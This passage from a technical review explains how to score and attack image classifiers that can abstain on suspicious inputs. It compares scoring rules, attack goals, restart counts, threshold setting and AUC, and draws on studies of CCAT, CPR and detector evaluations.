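At equal budgets, abstention seems to add between 9 and 17 points, but it adds nothing compared with an always-answering classifier at half the budget. The near-perfect match in the second comparison is partly luck, because the two kinds of classifier faced different attacks, but the theorem gives reason to expect it. The 17-point gain also overstates the benefit of abstention, because 42.9% is a poor result for that network. RobustBench lists a classifier with the same architecture, trained on 20 million synthetic images, at 67.73%.

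A lenient score above the best always-answering score at ε/2 deserves the same scrutiny as a record in ordinary classification. A lower score is plausible but isn't evidence that the network is better. Neither comparison shows whether abstention helps a particular user. To measure that, a tester has to keep the network and the attack budget fixed and report the failures with and without the option to abstain, as in the CIFAR-10 figures for CPR.

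The choice of network can matter more than the option to abstain. CPR's best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 57.1% under the lenient rule. The top classifier on RobustBench never abstains, so it scores 73.71% under either rule. It was trained on far more data and tested against different attacks, but a designer choosing between these two systems would get more protection from the one that never abstains.

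## Matching the attack and the threshold to the scoring rule

The scores compared so far are only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them. Each scoring rule gives the attacker a different goal, and a tester who runs an attack designed for a different goal will miss failures and report an error rate that is too low.

The usual attack on a classifier lowers the score of the correct class until another class overtakes it. This works well if the classifier always answers, but can be misleading if it abstains below a threshold. Suppose the sign reader's threshold is 0.80, and an attacker can turn a "60" sign into either of two images. The reader scores the first image 0.02 for "60" and 0.55 for "80", and the second 0.12 for "60" and 0.85 for "80". The usual attack selects the first image because its score for "60" is lower, but the reader abstains on that image and would have given a wrong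 answer only on the second.

| Scoring rule | What the attacker should look for |
|---|---|
| Every abstention is an error | Any change that lowers confidence below the threshold or changes the label |
| Abstentions on altered inputs are excused | A wrong answer with confidence above the threshold |
| Abstentions are left out of the count | A confident wrong answer, or failing that an abstention, which removes a right answer from the count |
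| Each abstention has a fixed price | A confident wrong answer, or failing that an abstention |
| The price falls with distance | A confident wrong answer anywhere in the budget, or failing that the abstention nearest to the clean input |

For the invented classifier with 100 test images, an attack that doesn't match the scoring rule would greatly understate the error. The classifier's robust error with detection is 40%. A tester who only tried to lower its confidence would cause many abstentions, but this measure excuses them, so the tester would report only 10%, the share of images that fail when clean. The classifier's standard robust error is 80%, but a tester who looked only for confident wrong answers, and scored the clean image whenever the search failed, would report 40%.

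### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. One attacker did not know about the detector, one knew how its designers had trained it but had no copy, and one knew everything about it.

One of the detectors was a second network trained to tell clean images from altered ones. It caught 98% of the handwritten digits altered by the attacker who did not know about it. The fully informed attacker treated an alarm as one more class to avoid, and fooled the classifier and the detector together every time. This took changes that were on average only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone. Of the ten detectors, five made the informed attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images.

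Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious formula for the attacker's goal often made a defence look much stronger than it was. The formula must balance fooling the system against keeping the change to the input small. If one of these terms varies far more than the other, no single weighting works throughout the search. The detectors they tested are now of historical interest, but people testing newer ones face the same problem.

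### One run compared with eighty-four

An attack with the right goal can still miss most failures if the tester runs it only once. Stutz and colleagues attacked CCAT, their classifier trained to lose confidence on altered images, by raising its confidence in the most likely wrong class. They used seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept the most confident wrong answer for each image. The table gives their thresholded robust error on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) at a budget of 0.03.

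| Attack | CCAT | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Worst result for each image over all attacks | 39.1% | 56.0% |
| Best single run | 23.6% | 52.1% |
| Second-best single run | 13.7% | 52.0% |
| Fifth-best single run | 12.5% | 51.4% |

For the adversarially trained network, the best single attack run came within 4 percentage points of the error found by the full set of attacks, but for CCAT it missed about 40% of the failures. A tester who relied on the best single run would have reported CCAT's error as less than half that of adversarial training, while under the full set of attacks it is about 70% as high.

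On CIFAR-10, the number of attacks changes which network has the lower error. With one long attack run started from the clean image, CCAT's error was 41.3% and the adversarially trained network's was 60.8%. With all the attacks combined, CCAT's error was 68.4% and the other network's was 62.7%.

The measured error also depends on the length of the search and where it starts. On SVHN, a single run against CCAT that started at the clean image found an error of 5.0% after 200 steps and 22.8% after 1,000. A run from a random starting point found only 5.2% after 2,000 steps, probably because CCAT gives all classes nearly equal scores over most of the budget, so a search that starts there has little gradient to follow. If the measured error is still rising as the tester adds steps or restarts, the test has not yet found the worst case.

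### Two searches for each image

If the penalty for abstaining falls as the perturbation grows, the evaluation requires two separate searches. For each point on the robust error curve, Chen and colleagues look for an abstention within a fraction α of the perturbation budget, and for an accepted wrong answer anywhere in the budget. Against CCAT, the search for abstentions lowers the confidence of whichever class has the highest confidence. The search for wrong answers targets each wrong class in turn and keeps the result with the highest confidence.

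Attacks on other designs need other goals. To make RCD abstain, an attacker raises the score of RCD's extra class for suspicious inputs. CPR, Chen and colleagues' own defence, checks each image by running a short attack on it, so an attacker who wants CPR to give a wrong answer needs a wrong label that survives this check. On SVHN, under the lenient rule, the TRADES version of CPR had a robust accuracy of 71.1% against AutoAttack, which looks only for a wrong label, and 62.9% against an attack that sought the same wrong label before and after the check.

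No single attack was best at forcing abstentions. On handwritten digits, an attack that tried to change the label during the check reduced the TRADES version of CPR to 0.4% robust accuracy under the strict rule. When the underlying network had ordinary adversarial training instead, the same attack left robust accuracy at 65.8%, while an attack that lowered confidence before and after the check reduced it to 12.3%. Chen and colleagues therefore combine all their attacks and count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds.

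CCAT did worse in these tests than in its designers' tests, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to using stronger attacks. Under the lenient rule, it failed on 54.7% of the house numbers, compared with the 39.1% Stutz and colleagues reported. These figures are not directly comparable because the studies used separately trained networks, slightly different budgets, and different thresholds and scoring rules.

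The scoring rule doesn't explain the whole gap. Chen and colleagues' version of CCAT misclassified or abstained on about 8.6% of clean house numbers, and the lenient rule counts all of these. Even without them, about 46% of the images must have had an accepted wrong answer. That is still well above 39.1%, although the stricter threshold should have helped CCAT. Stronger attacks and a different training run could both have contributed to the difference.

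### An attack that leaves accuracy unchanged

Some attacks change a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes one that makes a network less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. The attack moves correctly classified images towards the boundary between classes without crossing it, and moves misclassified images away from the boundary. If a change would alter the predicted label, the attack makes the change smaller. The attacker needs to know the correct labels or have another model that guesses them well.

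The changes can be tiny because they don't have to move an image across a decision boundary. The smallest size tested was about an eighth of one step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The largest was about 13 steps, and at that size roughly 20% of one network's most confident answers on ImageNet were wrong. The attack also works without access to the target network, by using other networks as stand-ins.

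Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wanted to bankrupt the lender could raise the model's confidence in applicants who will default. A lender who monitored only the model's accuracy would not notice the attack.

The scoring rule determines whether a test registers this attack. Suppose a classifier picks the right label for 80 of 100 images. With its confidence threshold, it answers 70 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and abstains on 25. Under the attack, it answers 40 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and abstains on 45.

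| Measure | Clean images | Under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Labels right, ignoring the threshold | 80% | 80% |
| Standard robust error | 30% | 60% |
| Robust error with detection | 30% | 30% |
| Adversarial error (accepted wrong answers) | 5% | 15% |
| Selective risk | 6.7% | 27.3% |
| Average loss at a price of 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.285 |

Robust error with detection does not change. The 30 new abstentions are on altered images, so it does not count them as failures. The 10 new wrong answers are on images that the classifier declined when they were clean, so it had already counted those images as failures. Standard robust error reflects only the lost right answers, and adversarial error reflects only the added wrong ones. Selective risk and a fixed penalty for abstaining reflect both. A penalty that falls with distance from the clean image would count the lost answers at nearly the full penalty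 if the changes were small compared with the budget.

### Setting the threshold before the attack

The threshold needs as much care as the attack, because a stricter threshold reduces the number of accepted wrong answers however good the classifier is. Stutz and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both set it using 1,000 clean images that they exclude from the rest of the test. They choose the threshold that rejects a fixed share of the images the classifier labels correctly. Stutz and colleagues use 1%, and Chen and colleagues use 1% or 5%, depending on the dataset.

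The choice of share can matter a lot. Stutz and colleagues repeated their tests with larger losses.

| Right answers lost on clean images | CCAT, digits | CCAT, SVHN | Adversarial training, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.4% | 39.1% | 56.0% |
| 2% | 5.7% | 37.6% | 53.7% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 36.5% | 49.2% |

On digits, CCAT's error halves with no change to the network, but Stutz and colleagues consider the improvements too small to justify declining so many more clean images.

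A threshold set on clean images does not depend on the attack, so every classifier in a comparison faces the same condition. If a tester chooses the threshold after seeing the attacked images, the result describes a system that nobody could have built in advance. Suppose one attack produces wrong answers with confidence between 0.70 and 0.75. The tester can then set the threshold at 0.76 and report that no attack succeeds, but an attacker who knows the threshold will keep searching until a wrong answer has confidence 0.77.

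Training a detector on the attacks used in the test gives it a similar advantage. Stutz and colleagues compared CCAT with two older detectors whose final stage they trained separately for each type of attack, and acknowledge that this favoured the detectors. Even so, the detectors had errors of 73.0% and 91.0% on SVHN against attacks designed to produce confident wrong answers, compared with CCAT's 39.1%.

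Sournac and colleagues' figures for coverage at a 5% error rate also use a threshold fitted to the attacked images, so they are best read as an upper limit on the coverage an operator could achieve with a threshold fixed beforehand.

### The area under the ROC curve

Many papers on detectors avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of clean images the system accepts against the share of successful attacks it accepts, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that the system scores a random clean image as more trustworthy than a random successful attack. It is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing.

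Stutz and colleagues leave the AUC out of their main results because most of the curve describes thresholds that nobody would use. They consider a system unacceptable if it declines 30% of the clean images it could classify correctly, however many attacks it stops. Their tests also show that the AUC can be a poor guide to thresholded robust error. Among the versions of CCAT they trained for SVHN, the one with the highest AUC (74%) had a thresholded robust error of 43.0%, while one with an AUC of 64% had the lowest error, 32.8%.

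AUC alone does not determine robust error, because it covers only attacks that changed the label and does not measure how many did. Suppose two systems have the same AUC, and each catches 40% of successful attacks at its chosen threshold. If attackers can change the label on 20 of 100 images in the first system and 90 of 100 in the second, the first accepts 12 wrong answers and the second accepts 54.

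Counting only successful attacks also leaves out mistakes on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues' adversarially trained network let through attacks on 47.6% of images, but its thresholded robust error was 62.7%. The difference comes from images that the network gets wrong without any attack.

### A detector from November 2026

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) follow some of these practices in *Learning to Verify*. They keep an ordinary classifier and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The system abstains when the verifier gives too low a probability to the class the classifier chose. The verifier's training includes altered images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier itself.

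Their attacks target the system's weak point by aiming for both a chosen wrong label and the verifier's approval. They also attack each rival detector through its own score. Under these attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a detector that relies on the classifier's confidence had an AUC of 2.7%, meaning it nearly always rated the altered images as more trustworthy than the clean ones. It accepted 99.4% of the successful attacks. The verifier had an AUC of 79.1% and accepted 57.2% of the successful attacks, but it accepted 95.6% when the attack limited straight-line distance instead.

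Each class has its own threshold, set on held-out clean images to decline the 5% in that class with the lowest confidence. The classifier gets some of the held-out images wrong, so the share of correct answers lost may differ from 5%.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far do not report a robust error, but it can be roughly estimated for CIFAR-10 from their other figures. The classifier labels about 93% of clean images correctly. At least 96.4% of the attacks changed the label as intended, and the system accepted 57.2% of those, so it would accept a wrong answer caused by the attack on about 51% of all images. Adding the 7% that the classifier gets wrong without an attack brings robust error with detection to about 58%. The true figure is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out false alarms and an attacker could try all nine wrong classes on each image.

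Even a rough estimate of standard robust error is impossible, because none of the attacks was designed to force an abstention. For Yun and colleagues' layer-based detector, robust error with detection is also impossible to calculate, because the false-alarm rates are missing.

### What a reader needs to recompute a score

Three shares are enough to move between all the rules that ignore distance:

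- A, the standard robust error, from attacks that seek abstentions as well as wrong answers
- B, the robust error with detection, from attacks that seek confident wrong answers
- p, the share of images on which the classifier abstains when they are clean and never gives an accepted wrong answer

If the attacker causes a wrong answer wherever possible and otherwise an abstention, then

accepted wrong answers = B − p
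abstentions = A − B + p
selective risk = (B − p) ÷ (1 − A + B − p)
average loss at a fixed price c = (B − p) + c × (A − B + p)

For the invented classifier with 100 images, A is 80%, B is 40% and p is 3%. The formulas give 37% accepted wrong answers, 43% abstentions, a selective risk of 64.9%, and a loss of 0.499 when each abstention counts as 0.3 of an error. Counting the images directly gives the same values.

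These figures mean little unless the tester also states the attack budget and its distance measure, the rejection threshold, the data used to set that threshold, and the share of correctly classified clean inputs it rejects. Readers also need to know the goal of each attack, the number of restarts, and whether adding more restarts still raised the error. They need to know which image the tester scored when an attack failed, because AutoAttack returns the clean image in that case.

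A different threshold would change all three shares. If a classifier abstains on low confidence, then for each image a tester can publish the classifier's answer and confidence on the clean version, the highest confidence found for a wrong answer, and the lowest confidence found for any answer. Readers can then see which images would fail at a threshold of their choice.

Scoring with an abstention penalty that depends on distance also requires either the curve of robust error or the size of the smallest change that forced an abstention on each image. Chen and colleagues measured their curves at ten points and connected them with straight lines, but only two of the points, at 50% and 100% of the budget, are above 30% of the budget. Their data therefore give a good estimate of the loss for a penalty that falls to zero early, but a much rougher one for a penalty that stays high over most of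 the budget.
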